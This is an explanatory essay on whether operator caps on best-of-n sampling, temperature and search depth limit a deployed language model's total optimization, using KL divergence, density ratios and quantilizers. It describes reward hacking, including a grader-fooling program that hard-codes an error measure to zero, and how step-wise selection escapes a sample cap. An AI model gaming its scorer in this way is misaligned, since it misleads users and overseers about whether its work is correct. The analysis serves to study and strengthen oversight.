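# Selection that operators can cap and optimization trained into the model

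## The settings an operator controls and the argument for relying on them

Companies deploy large language models, which are programs that continue text, as chat assistants, coding tools and agents that carry out tasks on a computer. A deployed model's outputs usually lean toward some goal, such as code that runs or answers that users rate highly. Part of that lean comes from training before deployment, and part may come from software that has the model generate several outputs and keeps the best. An operator can check how many outputs the system generates and lower the number, but has no similar way to see how much of the lean training has built into the model. The practical question is whether limiting the number of outputs also limits how strongly the whole system pushes toward its goal.

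### How a model produces an answer

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In each run, called a forward pass, its network uses the text so far to compute a probability for every token that could come next. *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (Anand, Ramesh and colleagues, 2026) sketches a forward pass as a path from the context through the network's layers to a distribution over tokens. The software draws one token at random from that distribution, appends it to the text, and runs the network again. A program of 500 tokens takes 500 forward passes.

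Multiplying the probabilities along the way gives the probability of the whole answer. For a prompt x and an answer y made of tokens y₁, y₂ and so on,

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

The model implicitly assigns a probability to every possible answer, although it never lists them. This makes it a policy, which *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) defines as a map from a prompt to a distribution over outputs. Sampling means drawing one answer from that distribution, and a second draw on the same prompt will often give a different answer. A setting called temperature sharpens or flattens the token probabilities used in sampling. At temperatures near zero, the model almost always picks the most likely token.

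Many models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they give an answer. The model samples this text token by token, like the rest of its output, and each token becomes input to later forward passes, so the model can carry intermediate results forward. Anand and colleagues report that this often helps with arithmetic and multi-step deduction, but they warn that the written steps may be a rationalization after the fact.

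A scorer is any procedure that rates a finished answer. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) lists the common kinds: unit tests (small checks that run a program on chosen inputs and compare the results), majority votes among answers, other language models acting as judges, and reward models, which are networks trained to predict a rating. Best-of-n draws n answers and returns the one the scorer rates highest. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) treats the result as a new policy, identical to the old one when n = 1. In one of its examples, a model outputs 0 or 1 with equal probability and the scorer prefers 1. One draw yields 1 half the time, and n draws yield at least one 1 with probability 1 − 1/2ⁿ. At n = 16, the system outputs 0 once in 65,536 attempts on average, although the network itself has not changed.

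In reinforcement learning, the developer has the model answer training prompts, scores the answers, and adjusts the network's weights to make high-scoring answers more probable. In a common version, which *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* (2026) sets out, the model produces K answers to one prompt, and each answer gets a weight equal to its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. For example, if two of eight sampled programs pass the tests (score 1) and six fail (score 0), the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each passing program gets a weight of about +1.7 and each failing one about −0.6. The update then makes the tokens in the passing programs more probable and those in the failing programs less probable. After many such rounds, the model tends to score well even on a single draw, and this learned tendency toward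 high scores is called trained-in optimization.

### What the operator sets and what the developer fixed

The developer trains a model, and the operator later deploys it and chooses its run-time settings. One company may do both, but it can change different things in each role.

Ordinary code around the model builds the prompt, calls the network, runs tools and handles the answers. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as a language model plus this code, which it calls the harness. Outer selection happens in the harness. Besides best-of-n, it includes beam search, which keeps a few of the most promising partial answers at each step, and tree search, which branches from partial answers and drops the weak ones.

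The visible settings are the limits that an operator can read and change: the number of samples, the temperature, the depth of any search, the token budget, and an effort level that governs how much the model reasons. Some products expose a few of these. OpenAI's *Command line options*, the reference page for the coding agent Codex, lists a flag for the number of best-of-n attempts on a cloud task, which accepts values from 1 to 4 and defaults to 1. OpenAI's *Introducing Codex* mentions a "reasoning effort" setting, which was at medium when the product launched. A research system from the Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab allows at most eight rounds of revision per attempt and ten candidate edits per task. It keeps the three edits that pass the most tests, then runs a separate selection step on them.

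Codex has other settings, such as the sandbox and the approval policy, which restrict what the agent may do but do not control how many candidates compete. The operator can also switch to a different model. This replaces at once everything the developer fixed (the architecture, the training data, the rewards and how long reinforcement learning ran), but the operator still cannot adjust any of it.

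### A coding assistant that draws 16 programs

For example, an assistant that repairs software might receive a user's report that a calendar function drops the last of several overlapping bookings. The harness sends the report to the model 16 times, runs the project's tests on each of the 16 candidate programs, and returns the one that passes the most tests, breaking ties at random.

This is close to published practice. *Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning for Sound and Adversarial Test Generation in Code LLMs* (2026) describes the same rule with tests that the model writes itself. The model writes M tests for each of N candidates, and every candidate is run on all the tests. With 16 candidates and five tests for each, one answer requires 80 tests and 1,280 executions. For the "high compute" scores in *Introducing Claude 4* (May 2025), Anthropic sampled several attempts in parallel, discarded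 patches that broke the visible tests, and used an internal scoring model to choose among the rest. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software problems, Claude Opus 4 rose from 72.5% to 79.4% and Claude Sonnet 4 from 72.7% to 80.2%.

Optimization can enter the assistant's answer at four places.

| Place | In the coding assistant | Who can limit it |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Reinforcement learning rewarded programs that passed tests | The developer, before deployment |
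| Forward pass | The network computes each next token and may weigh alternatives without writing them down | The developer, through the architecture and the weights |
| Reasoning text | The model writes out a plan, tries a repair, abandons it and tries another | The operator, through the token budget and effort level |
| Outer selection | The harness tests 16 programs and keeps one | The operator, through the number of samples |

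A coding agent's reasoning text may include actions. According to OpenAI, Codex can edit files and run tests, linters (programs that flag suspicious code) and type checkers within a single task. Each of the 16 attempts may therefore contain several rounds of writing, testing and rewriting, which the number 16 does not include.

### Why cap the number of draws

Cost is one reason, and the other is that scorers make mistakes, which a procedure that searches for high scores will find. *Scaling Agentic Verifier for Competitive Coding* (2026) points out that test suites check only some of the inputs a program might meet, so a wrong program can pass them all. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) reports an example from an audit of automatic graders. One task called for a fluid-dynamics solver, which normally divides space into a grid and computes the flow cell by cell.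 A 134-line program with no grid got full marks by evaluating the exact solutions printed in the task's specification and hard-coding one of the error measures to zero.

Repeated drawing makes such errors more likely to reach the user. Suppose the calendar bug is hard, so that only one sampled program in 50 is correct, and that every correct program passes all the tests, as do 5% of the wrong ones. A single draw gives a program that passes everything 6.9% of the time, correct in 2% of cases and wrong in 4.9%. With 16 draws, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − (1 − 0.069)¹⁶, or about 68%, by the formula Iyengar derives for a random choice among accepted candidates. The user gets a correct program 20% of the time and a wrong one that passes every test 48% of the time, and the test report looks the same in both cases. If a hidden bug does as much harm as a working program does good, each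 additional draw on this task leaves the user worse off on average.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) measured this trade-off in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*. They generated 200 programs per task on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, accepted the first that passed the standard tests, and used a fuller test suite to check whether it was correct. When wrong programs carried a penalty, the best number of attempts was often below ten, even if computation was assumed to be free, and for some weak models it was zero. The models were of the Llama 3.1 generation, and stronger ones produced fewer false passes, so the numbers are dated, but the trade-off arises with any scorer that sometimes accepts wrong work.

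Adding more scorers may not help much. Iyengar found that a third of the wrong answers on a mathematics benchmark fooled at least six of eight language-model judges. Reward models are subject to a winner's curse, which Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) describe in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*. The highest bidder in an auction tends to have overestimated the prize, and the top-rated of n answers is likewise disproportionately one that the scorer overrated. True quality can then rise with n for a while and fall afterwards. Khalaf and colleagues prove that, under certain regularity conditions, the curve has at most one turning point, so it is feasible to look for that point and set n there. Quality may also rise throughout, in which case a cap only reduces it.

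An operator could instead change the selection rule. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, propose a variant of best-of-n that provably removes this kind of exploitation in their setting. A cap is cruder, but it is easy to set and check.

*Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (2026) notes that optimizing a flawed score too much can reduce true quality, whether through reinforcement learning or at run time. An operator who caps n out of worry about the scorer therefore has reason to care about the total optimization behind an output, but the cap limits only the part done at run time.

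### The argument

To rely on the cap for the total, the operator needs three premises.

- **P1.** A cap on outer selection limits how far selection can push outputs beyond what one sample would give.
- **P2.** The model's single-sample behaviour is a known, weakly optimized starting point.
- **P3.** A single sample contains no further search that the settings leave unlimited.

The argument's conclusion is that the settings bound the system's effective optimization. Effective optimization is how far the whole system pushes its outputs toward high scores, measured from a stated reference distribution such as that of the model before reinforcement learning.

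The intuition behind P1 is that the harness can return only what the model has produced. If none of the 16 programs fixes the calendar bug, testing will not yield one that does. *Entropy-Regularized Rank-Masked Policy Optimization for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning in Code Generation* (2026) states that the chance of having a correct candidate limits what selection can achieve, while further training of the policy can raise that chance. For best-of-n, Beirami and colleagues prove an upper bound on drift from the original policy, and this bound grows only with the logarithm of n.

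P1 counts optimization from a baseline that P2 supplies. In Anthropic's figures for Opus 4, parallel attempts and selection raise the success rate from 72.5%, the level before any selection by the harness, to 79.4%. A success rate doesn't measure optimization, but the figures show the relevant split, with P1 covering the last seven points or so and P2 having to cover everything below them. In P2, "known" means that the operator has grounds for saying how far a single sample already lies from the reference distribution, and "weakly optimized" means that this distance is small.

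P3 concerns what counts as one sample. The cap of 16 is informative if each attempt is one candidate, but less so if the model drafts and compares twenty repairs in its reasoning before choosing one, or does something equivalent inside the forward pass. P3 allows search within a sample as long as some setting, such as the token budget, limits it.

The argument adds the increase from selection to the model's starting level. The total has a ceiling if the increase has a ceiling (P1), the starting level is known and low (P2), and the model runs no unlimited search of its own (P3). Without P2, the cap limits only the increase over an unknown starting level. Without P3, the operator has counted the samples but not the candidates the model considered internally while producing them. P1 is a claim about probabilities, and a proof can settle it once "how far" has a unit. P2 and P3 are claims about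 particular trained models, so an operator can check them only with evidence about those models.

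## Ways to measure how strongly a system is optimized

P1 and P2 both refer to how far a system pushes its outputs, which must be measured in some unit and from some starting point. The three units in use are optimization power, KL divergence and the maximum density ratio. All three compare the deployed system with a reference distribution, but a system can score low on one and very high on another.

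### Optimization power

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, proposed to rate a result by how improbable an equally good one would be without optimization. The measure needs a preference ordering over outcomes and a reference distribution. For an outcome y,

OP(y) = −log₂ (reference probability of an outcome at least as good as y).

If 1,024 programs are equally likely and the system returns the best of them, the probability that a random pick does at least as well is 1/1,024, so the optimization power is 10 bits. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) gives a smaller example, in which the second best of eight outcomes has a probability of 2/8, or 2 bits. Drawing 1,024 programs from a much larger supply and keeping the best also gives about 10 bits. If a system's output varies, we average over its outputs.

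The calendar bug illustrates all three measures. Suppose the reference model repairs it in 10% of attempts and the deployed system in 90%, and all working repairs are equally good. A working repair then scores −log₂ 0.1 = 3.3 bits and a failed one scores 0, so the system averages 3.0 bits.

The formula uses only ranks, so it does not measure how much better one outcome is than another. The second best of three outcomes gets the same figure whether it is almost as good as the best or barely better than the worst. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* tries to fix this by using utilities, but then including one terrible outcome that never occurs can make the figure arbitrarily low. Even without optimization, the average figure is above zero. It is 1.1 bits for a random draw from eight equally likely, ranked outcomes. With a pass-or-fail scorer, no system can exceed a fixed maximum, here 3.3 bits,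 however strongly it optimizes.

Bits of optimization also don't measure effort. A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* imagined two adjacent buttons, one that brings about the best possible world and one that delivers a taco. Pressing the first counts for vastly more bits, although both are equally easy to press. This is not a serious defect for an operator, who cares about the result, because a heavily trained model may produce a rare result with little computation.

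### KL divergence and the maximum density ratio

KL divergence measures how much the whole distribution of answers has changed, with no reference to any goal:

KL(system ‖ reference) = Σ system(y) × ln [system(y) / reference(y)],

where the sum runs over all possible answers. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, which equals 1.44 bits. Suppose the system in the example has multiplied the probability of every working repair by 9 and divided that of every failed one by 9. The divergence is 0.9 × ln 9 − 0.1 × ln 9 = 1.76 nats, or 2.5 bits. Anyone who can compute both models' probabilities can estimate it by sampling answers from the system and averaging the log-ratios.

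The divergence is an average, so it can hide rare, drastic changes. Suppose a program that deletes the bookings database has a reference probability of one in a billion, the system returns it 1% of the time, and all other answers keep their relative proportions. The divergence is 0.15 nats, less than a tenth of the divergence from the harmless improvement in bug repair.

The maximum density ratio picks up that change:

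D = the largest value of system(y) / reference(y) over all answers y.

The probability ratio between the system and the reference is 9 for the bug repair and ten million for the deleted database. If no single answer is more than D times as likely under the system as under the reference, then no set of answers is either. A known D therefore limits every kind of output: anything with reference probability p has probability at most D × p under the system. With D = 9, a disaster with a reference probability of one in a million has a probability of at most nine in a million. A small KL divergence gives no comparable protection against rare events.

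The drawback of the guarantee is that a single answer can determine D. An answer whose probability rises from one in a trillion to one in a million can make D = 1,000,000, although hardly any user will ever see it. Sampling cannot establish D because the sample may not include the answer with the largest ratio, so establishing it requires a proof about how the system works.

### Every figure depends on the reference

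An evaluator can measure the same system against three baselines. For example, text sampled from human writing might supply a working repair once in a million attempts, the pretrained model (trained to predict text, before any reinforcement learning) once in a thousand, and the deployed model once in two. With 16 draws from the deployed model and reliable tests, the system almost always returns a working repair.

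| Reference distribution | Chance of a working repair | Optimization power of a working repair |
|---|---|---|
| The deployed model, one draw | 1 in 2 | 1 bit |
| The pretrained model | 1 in 1,000 | about 10 bits |
| Human text | 1 in 1,000,000 | about 20 bits |

The numbers are invented, but the pattern also holds for the other two measures, which are at least about as high in each row when expressed in bits. Between the pretrained model and the final output, training multiplied the chance of success by 500 and selection doubled it, so training accounts for nine of the ten bits. An operator who measures from the deployed model gets only 1 bit, which leaves out the optimization from training.

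Yudkowsky made the same point about human judges. A solution that comes to a person without effort seems probable, so the person sees little optimization in it, even if a chimpanzee would never find it. He also compared the views from outside and inside the chess computer Deep Blue. Its programmers did the work of optimization once, while the machine had to optimize each game separately.

Commenters on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* disputed whether such a measure describes the world. One objected that a person who knew everything about an optimizer would expect its results, so nothing would count as an optimizer. The reply was that the measure expresses how surprising the result would be if no optimizer were present, which full knowledge of the optimizer doesn't change. Another commenter held that finding the right default distribution is the entire problem. This problem is milder for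 language models, at least if the pretrained model serves as the default, because its developer can run it. Human text could also serve as the default, but it has no explicit probabilities, so another model has to estimate them. An operator who rents access to a finished model can usually run neither the pretrained model nor the estimating model, so the finished model's own policy is the only default available.

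The argument for relying on the settings adds the increase from selection to the model's starting level, but this addition is valid only in some units. It works with the logarithms of maximum density ratios. For each answer, the density ratio of the system to the pretrained model equals the ratio of the system to the deployed model times the ratio of the deployed model to the pretrained model. The maximum of this product can't exceed the product of the two maxima, so the sum of the logarithms of those maxima is an upper bound on the logarithm for the whole system.

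The KL divergence produced by training and selection together can be much larger than the sum of the divergences for each step. Suppose reinforcement learning has raised the probability of the database-deleting program from one in a billion to 1%, a divergence of 0.15 nats from the pretrained model. Suppose also that a faulty scorer gives that program the highest score and every other output the same lower score. Best-of-16 selection then returns the program 15% of the time. The resulting distribution is 0.27 nats from the deployed model but 2.66 nats from the pretrained model, more than six times the sum of the two steps. This happens because KL weights each log-ratio by how often the answer now occurs, so the ten-million-fold increase from training has a weight of 1% before selection and 15% after it. Small KL figures for training and selection therefore don't establish that the total is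 small.

### How true quality changes as KL grows

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) reports the founding experiment on these questions. The experiment tested how true quality changes as a system optimizes harder against an imperfect scorer. Collecting enough human judgements would have cost too much, so the researchers replaced the humans with a reward model of 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). This "gold" model compared 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used 90,000 of the comparisons to train proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a policy of 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy, by best-of-n or by reinforcement learning, and scored the results with the gold model.

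The gold score rose at first and later fell. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, Gao and colleagues fitted two curves to the gain in gold score:

best-of-n: R(d) = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d × (α − β × log d)

The constants α and β differ between the methods and depend on the proxy. Roughly, α sets how steeply the score climbs, and β sets how soon the damage from overoptimization exceeds the gain. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at d = α/β, where the KL divergence is four times its value at the peak and the system has lost everything it gained.

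Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-n curve using data up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats by the formula ln n − (n − 1)/n. They then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats, and the results matched the curve's prediction. The curve for reinforcement learning is less well supported near the start, where its slope is infinite, and they acknowledge that it probably fails there.

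Larger proxies and more comparisons gave better gold scores. Below about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of any size were hardly better than chance. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimization than the smaller policy because it started from a higher level, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL.

Gao and colleagues trace the loss to two sources. The first is the winner's curse, which arises because a proxy's score is partly noise. If true quality and noise are normally distributed with equal variance, half of any rise in the proxy score is a real gain in quality. This kind of noise makes quality rise more slowly but can't make it fall. They attribute the decline mainly to the second source, answers unlike those in the proxy's training data, for which its scores no longer track quality.

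These curves are averages over many prompts, and the scores for single prompts are much less orderly. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the best of 10 answers was a sponge, with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was a tornado, which raised the proxy score to 0.90 but lowered the gold score to −0.34. At n = 30,000, the best answer was a pothole, and the gold score rose to 0.55.

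The gold model is not a person, so the experiment would not reveal a mismatch between its ratings and what people want. The policies were also GPT-3-era models, and the paper warns that the curves may not hold for models that can deliberately manipulate the scorer.

### Why reinforcement learning uses more KL

For the same gain in gold score, reinforcement learning moved much further from the initial policy than best-of-n did. Best-of-n only chooses among samples from the initial policy, so doubling n adds at most 0.69 nats of KL divergence. In reinforcement learning, each update starts from the policy that the last update produced. Without a penalty for drifting, the KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps.

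Much of that movement may not serve the goal. Suppose the 10% of attempts that repair the calendar bug are spread evenly over 1,000 versions that differ only in variable names and layout. Best-of-n with ties broken at random raises the probability of all 1,000 equally, and reaching a 90% success rate requires a divergence of 1.76 nats, as before. Training might instead lead the model to produce a single version 90% of the time. The success rate and the optimization power are the same, but the divergence is 7.97 nats and the maximum density ratio rises from 9 to 9,000. Gao and colleagues make the general point that a policy can change in ways that raise KL without affecting either the proxy or the gold score.

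They also describe the opposite case, in which a very small but well-aimed change alters behaviour substantially. For example, a reference model might run a command that erases a server half the time. A system that always runs it differs from the reference model by 0.69 nats on that decision, no matter what the server holds.

For both reasons, the paper advises against using KL to compare the amount of optimization between methods, although KL gives clean trends within one method. The proxy score worked better as a common scale. Plotted against it, the gold scores of the two methods looked much more alike. They still differed somewhat, because with reinforcement learning the same gain in gold score at first came with a larger rise in the proxy score, and the gold score later peaked higher. But a proxy score is in the units of one particular scorer, and there is no obvious way to carry it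 over to another task.

This is a problem for an operator who wants to measure P1 and P2 on one scale. Ten nats of best-of-n and ten nats of reinforcement learning are the same distance from the initial policy, but they may reflect quite different amounts of pressure toward the goal.

### The square-root law

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) studied three methods that train a model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without a separate reward model. They trained models of 1 to 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts and measured quality by GPT-4's judgements. Quality again rose and then fell as KL grew, and when the limits on KL were loose, it often peaked after the first quarter of the training data. One method showed little or no decline at the largest model size.

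Gao and colleagues' reinforcement-learning curve fitted these results well, but so did a plain quadratic in d, the form they had found for best-of-n. The data from Rafailov and colleagues therefore give good support for the hump but don't show which formula is right.

Both formulas express gains in terms of the square root of KL. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) gives a theoretical reason for this by proving that the gain in reward can grow at most with √KL if extreme rewards are rare enough under the reference policy, roughly as rare as in a normal distribution. When more is known about the tails of the optimized policy, Mroueh obtains tighter limits from Rényi divergence, a family of measures that includes both KL and the logarithm of the maximum density ratio.

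Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, give a short proof for normally distributed rewards with standard deviation σ. Let K be the KL divergence from a reference policy that takes no account of reward. A standard inequality yields, for every positive number t,

gain ≤ K/t + t × σ²/2.

The right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K). For best-of-16, which has a KL of 1.84 nats, the bound is 1.92σ. A perfect scorer choosing among 16 such rewards gains 1.77σ on average, so the bound is fairly tight. Doubling the bound requires four times the KL.

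Their main addition is a second ceiling, set by the data behind the scorer. A dataset of M comparisons covers at most 2M answers and gives no information about the rest. If a fraction p of all answers is relevant to a given prompt, the combined result is

gain ≤ σ√(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}).

With 300,000 comparisons and p = 1%, the second term is 8.7 nats, and going further from the reference cannot raise the upper bound. This explains why gains level off but not why they turn negative, because a flat upper bound is compatible with any decline beneath it.

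The decline can be severe in the worst case. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) constructs an example in which best-of-n falls short of the ideal policy by at least a constant times √n times the scorer's error. One answer in the example does damage whenever it is drawn, and it is just common enough that n draws include it more than 95% of the time. Quadrupling n doubles the guaranteed loss, whereas the attainable gain grows only with the square root of the logarithm of n. The example rules out a general guarantee that a moderate n is safe with an imperfect scorer, though nothing suggests that ordinary prompts resemble it.

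Aouad and colleagues also ran experiments with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 8,192 draws per prompt. They varied the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the highest gold score that best-of-n reached. For the smallest proxy, a curve in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation and one in log M explained 99.0%, a difference that was not statistically significant. For the larger proxies, the advantage of the square root was clearer as long as the preference labels were free of noise. With noisy labels, all fits were somewhat worse. These experiments test the data term more than the √KL term. They included no reinforcement learning, but as a second method the team reweighted samples from the reference policy to approximate the result of ideal reinforcement learning with a KL penalty.

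The ceiling holds for any policy at a given KL divergence, whether selection or training produced it. A small divergence therefore limits the average gain, while a large one is compatible with a small or large gain. But the simple formula for the ceiling assumes a normal distribution. Suppose that, in the case of the deleted database, only the deletion had any value. At 0.15 nats the formula allows a gain of 0.55 standard deviations, but the actual gain is about 316.

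## What a cap on sampling and search guarantees

P1, the premise that a cap on outer selection limits how much selection can add, is true for best-of-n, which multiplies the probability of any outcome by at most n. Other run-time settings look just as modest but can multiply it by a trillion or more.

### The factor-n bound

Let A be any set of answers, such as all programs that delete user data, and let p be the probability that a single draw falls in A. The proof has two lines:

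1. The harness returns one of its n draws, so it can return an answer in A only if at least one draw is in A.
2. The probability that at least one draw is in A is at most p + p + … + p = n × p.

The n × p bound holds for any scorer, including a noisy one or one that an attacker has built to pick the worst answer available. It also holds when the draws are not independent. If they are independent, the exact ceiling is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, which is slightly below n × p when p is small. The n × p bound also implies that the density ratio between best-of-n and the model it samples from is at most n.

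Suppose a bad output has a probability of one in a million on a single draw, and the coding assistant handles 100,000 requests a day. Single draws produce 0.1 cases a day on average, or one every ten days. With n = 16, the expected number is at most 1.6 a day. The system comes close to that ceiling only if the scorer ranks the bad output above nearly everything else. If the score is unrelated to whether an output is bad, the rate stays at 0.1. To guarantee no more than one case a day on average, an operator must keep n at 10 or less.

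The operator has to measure p to do this calculation. Three million test draws with no bad outputs would give 95% confidence that p is below one in a million, if the test prompts resemble the real ones.

How much of the factor an answer receives depends on its rank. Beirami and colleagues show that when no two answers have the same score, best-of-n returns answer y with probability exactly F(y)ⁿ − F⁻(y)ⁿ, where F(y) is the chance that a single draw scores no higher than y, and F⁻(y) is the chance that it scores strictly lower. With n = 16, a rare answer at the top becomes almost 16 times as likely, while an equally rare answer of median rank becomes about 2,000 times less likely. Only about the top 17% of answers become more likely.

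The proof has two conditions that real harnesses can break. The harness must return a draw unchanged, so the bound doesn't cover a harness that merges two candidates into a third. All n draws must also come from the distribution on which the operator measured p. A harness that pastes the failed tests from one attempt into the prompt for the next samples from a different distribution each time, and p may be higher in those distributions. The Stanford system, with its eight rounds of revision, is an example.

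### How far best-of-n drifts in KL divergence

The same reasoning gives the KL formula for best-of-n. Describe each answer by its rank u, the fraction of single draws that score lower. For one draw, u is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The highest of n draws has density n × uⁿ⁻¹, so this is also the density ratio at rank u, and it reaches its maximum of n at u = 1. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of that ratio:

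KL = ∫₀¹ n uⁿ⁻¹ ln(n uⁿ⁻¹) du = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

The first term is the logarithm of the largest possible ratio. The second term, which is close to 1 nat for large n, is subtracted because most selected answers rank a little below the top. For n = 4, the result is 0.64 nats.

Many papers, including the study by Gao and colleagues, used this formula as the exact value of the divergence, but Beirami and colleagues prove that it is only an upper bound. In their example with two equally likely outputs, the true divergence approaches ln 2, or 0.69 nats, as n grows but never exceeds it, while the formula's value increases without limit. They differ because an output that starts at 50% can at most double in probability, no matter how many samples are drawn.

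The formula is accurate when every answer is improbable. If no answer has a probability above δ, the formula overstates the divergence by at most 2n(n − 1)δ. For n = 16 and δ of one in a million, that is less than 0.0005 nats. Programs of several hundred tokens will often meet this condition, because small differences in naming and layout spread the probability over many versions. Short factual answers don't meet it. When Beirami and colleagues asked the model Gemma 9B for the capital of France, the formula was already quite inaccurate at n of about 20.

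They also constructed a case in which the divergence levels off and later rises again. One of five possible outputs has the highest score but a probability of only 1 in 10,000. The divergence soon stops growing because the other four outputs offer little room for improvement. It climbs again around n = 10,000, when the draws begin to include the rare output. An operator who tested this system only up to n = 1,000 might conclude that more draws would make no difference.

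The correction favours the operator, since the true drift is never larger than the formula gives. But for rare disasters the factor-n bound is more useful, because a cap on KL would barely limit their probability.

### Quantilizers

The bound on probabilities also limits expected harm. Jessica Taylor showed this for a design called the quantilizer when she was a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains that a quantilizer starts with a distribution of actions, such as the actions a person might take, weighted by how likely they are. It ranks them by expected utility and picks at random from the top fraction q. With q = 1 it imitates the distribution, and as q approaches zero it becomes a maximizer.

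Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, sets out the key step, which is that a quantilizer chooses no action with more than 1/q times its original probability. Now suppose every action has some hidden cost, zero or greater, that the utility function leaves out. Each term in the average cost grows by at most 1/q, so the whole average does too:

expected cost of the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected cost of the original distribution.

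A quantilizer that picks from the top 10% therefore has an average hidden cost at most ten times that of the distribution it started from. For one that picks from the top 1%, the limit is a hundred times. Taylor also proved that if the average hidden cost under the original distribution is all we know about that cost, no other rule with the same guarantee achieves a higher expected utility.

*Quantilizers and Generative Models* points out that best-of-n is a rough quantilizer with q = 1/n. The cost theorem holds for it with the same factor, and it changes the original distribution less. A quantilizer with q = 1/16 always returns something from the top sixteenth, and its KL divergence from the original distribution is 2.77 nats. Best-of-16 misses the top sixteenth 36% of the time, and its divergence is at most 1.84 nats.

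The theorem fails if the hidden term can also be a large benefit. Suppose half of all ordinary answers have a hidden benefit of 1,000 and the other half have a hidden harm of 1,000. The distribution looks harmless because the average is zero. But if the scorer ranks the harmful half highest, a quantilizer with q of one half or less will always choose an answer with a harm of 1,000. Carey proves more generally that when hidden effects have no limit in either direction, only plain imitation of the original distribution keeps a guarantee.

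A commenter on *Quantilizers and Generative Models* objected that the guarantee also disappears if the hidden harm from an action has no upper limit. The theorem itself needs only the average harm, but the objection is sound in practice because nobody can estimate that average by sampling if it depends on an event too rare to appear in the sample.

Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated control tasks in which the stated reward differed from the true one. In one task, a one-legged robot called Hopper earned its stated reward for leaning forward, while its true score depended on staying up and moving ahead. In all three tasks, agents trained by reinforcement learning on the stated reward did well by that measure but badly by the true one, and the quantilizers beat them. Only the quantilizer for the top 1% in the Hopper task clearly beat plain imitation of human demonstrations, and quantilizers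 did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two tasks.

The theorem applied to only one of the tasks, a pinball game, and quantilizers showed no clear advantage there. This may be because Carey's quantilizers were networks trained to copy the best demonstrations, while the theorem covers only exact sampling from the top fraction. For the same reason, the theorem doesn't cover a model trained to copy the results of best-of-n.

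### Settings that allow much larger factors

Selection at each step is the most important exception. Suppose the model writes a program in 20 steps, and at each step the harness samples four continuations and keeps the highest-rated one. The factor-n bound applies to each step separately, so a complete program can become up to about a trillion (4²⁰) times as likely. Choosing the best of four complete programs also requires generating 80 steps, but it can make a program at most 4 times as likely.

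For example, suppose that a model writes a harmful program only if it takes the riskier of two equally likely options at all 20 steps. Without selection, this happens about once in a million programs. Now suppose that the harness draws four options at each step and the scorer always ranks the riskier one higher, perhaps because it makes the code shorter. At least one of the four draws is the riskier option with probability 15/16, so the harness returns the harmful program with probability (15/16)²⁰, or 27.5%. At 100,000 requests a day, that is 27,500 harmful programs. Best-of-4 on complete programs would return at most 0.4 a day.

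Each step adds at most 0.64 nats of KL divergence, and all 20 add at most 12.7. Best-of-n on complete programs would need about 900,000 draws to diverge that far. Developers select step by step because it is efficient. Beirami and colleagues note that choosing block by block generally reaches similar trade-offs between reward and KL with a tenth of the draws.

The trillion is a worst case. If the harm comes from a single unlikely step and the other steps don't affect its probability, the factor is still 4. Large factors arise when the scorer favors the same behavior at many steps in a row. Since the number of steps is the exponent in the bound, search depth deserves more caution than the number of draws per step. The exponent is easy to overlook with an agent. A harness that runs best-of-4 on every action of a 20-action task has the same worst case, but the operator's screen may show only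 the 4.

Lowering the temperature can also raise an output's probability by more than a factor of n, the number of samples. Suppose each token in a 100-token sequence is the most likely choice at its position, with probability 0.6. At temperature 1, the model produces this exact sequence with probability 0.6¹⁰⁰, or less than one in 10²². At temperature zero (greedy decoding), it produces the sequence every time, although n is 1 in both cases. Intermediate temperatures have a smaller effect. If the only alternative at each position has probability 0.4, a temperature of 0.5 raises 0.6 to 0.69 and makes the full sequence 1.6 million times as likely.

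For most prompts, lowering the temperature is harmless, because the most likely sequence is one of many similar answers and the chance of getting an answer of that kind barely changes. It matters when the single most likely answer is bad but most of the probability is on good ones. An operator might lower the temperature as a precaution, to make outputs vary less, and make a rare failure on that prompt certain. Measuring p at the temperature in use solves this, because the factor n then applies to that value.

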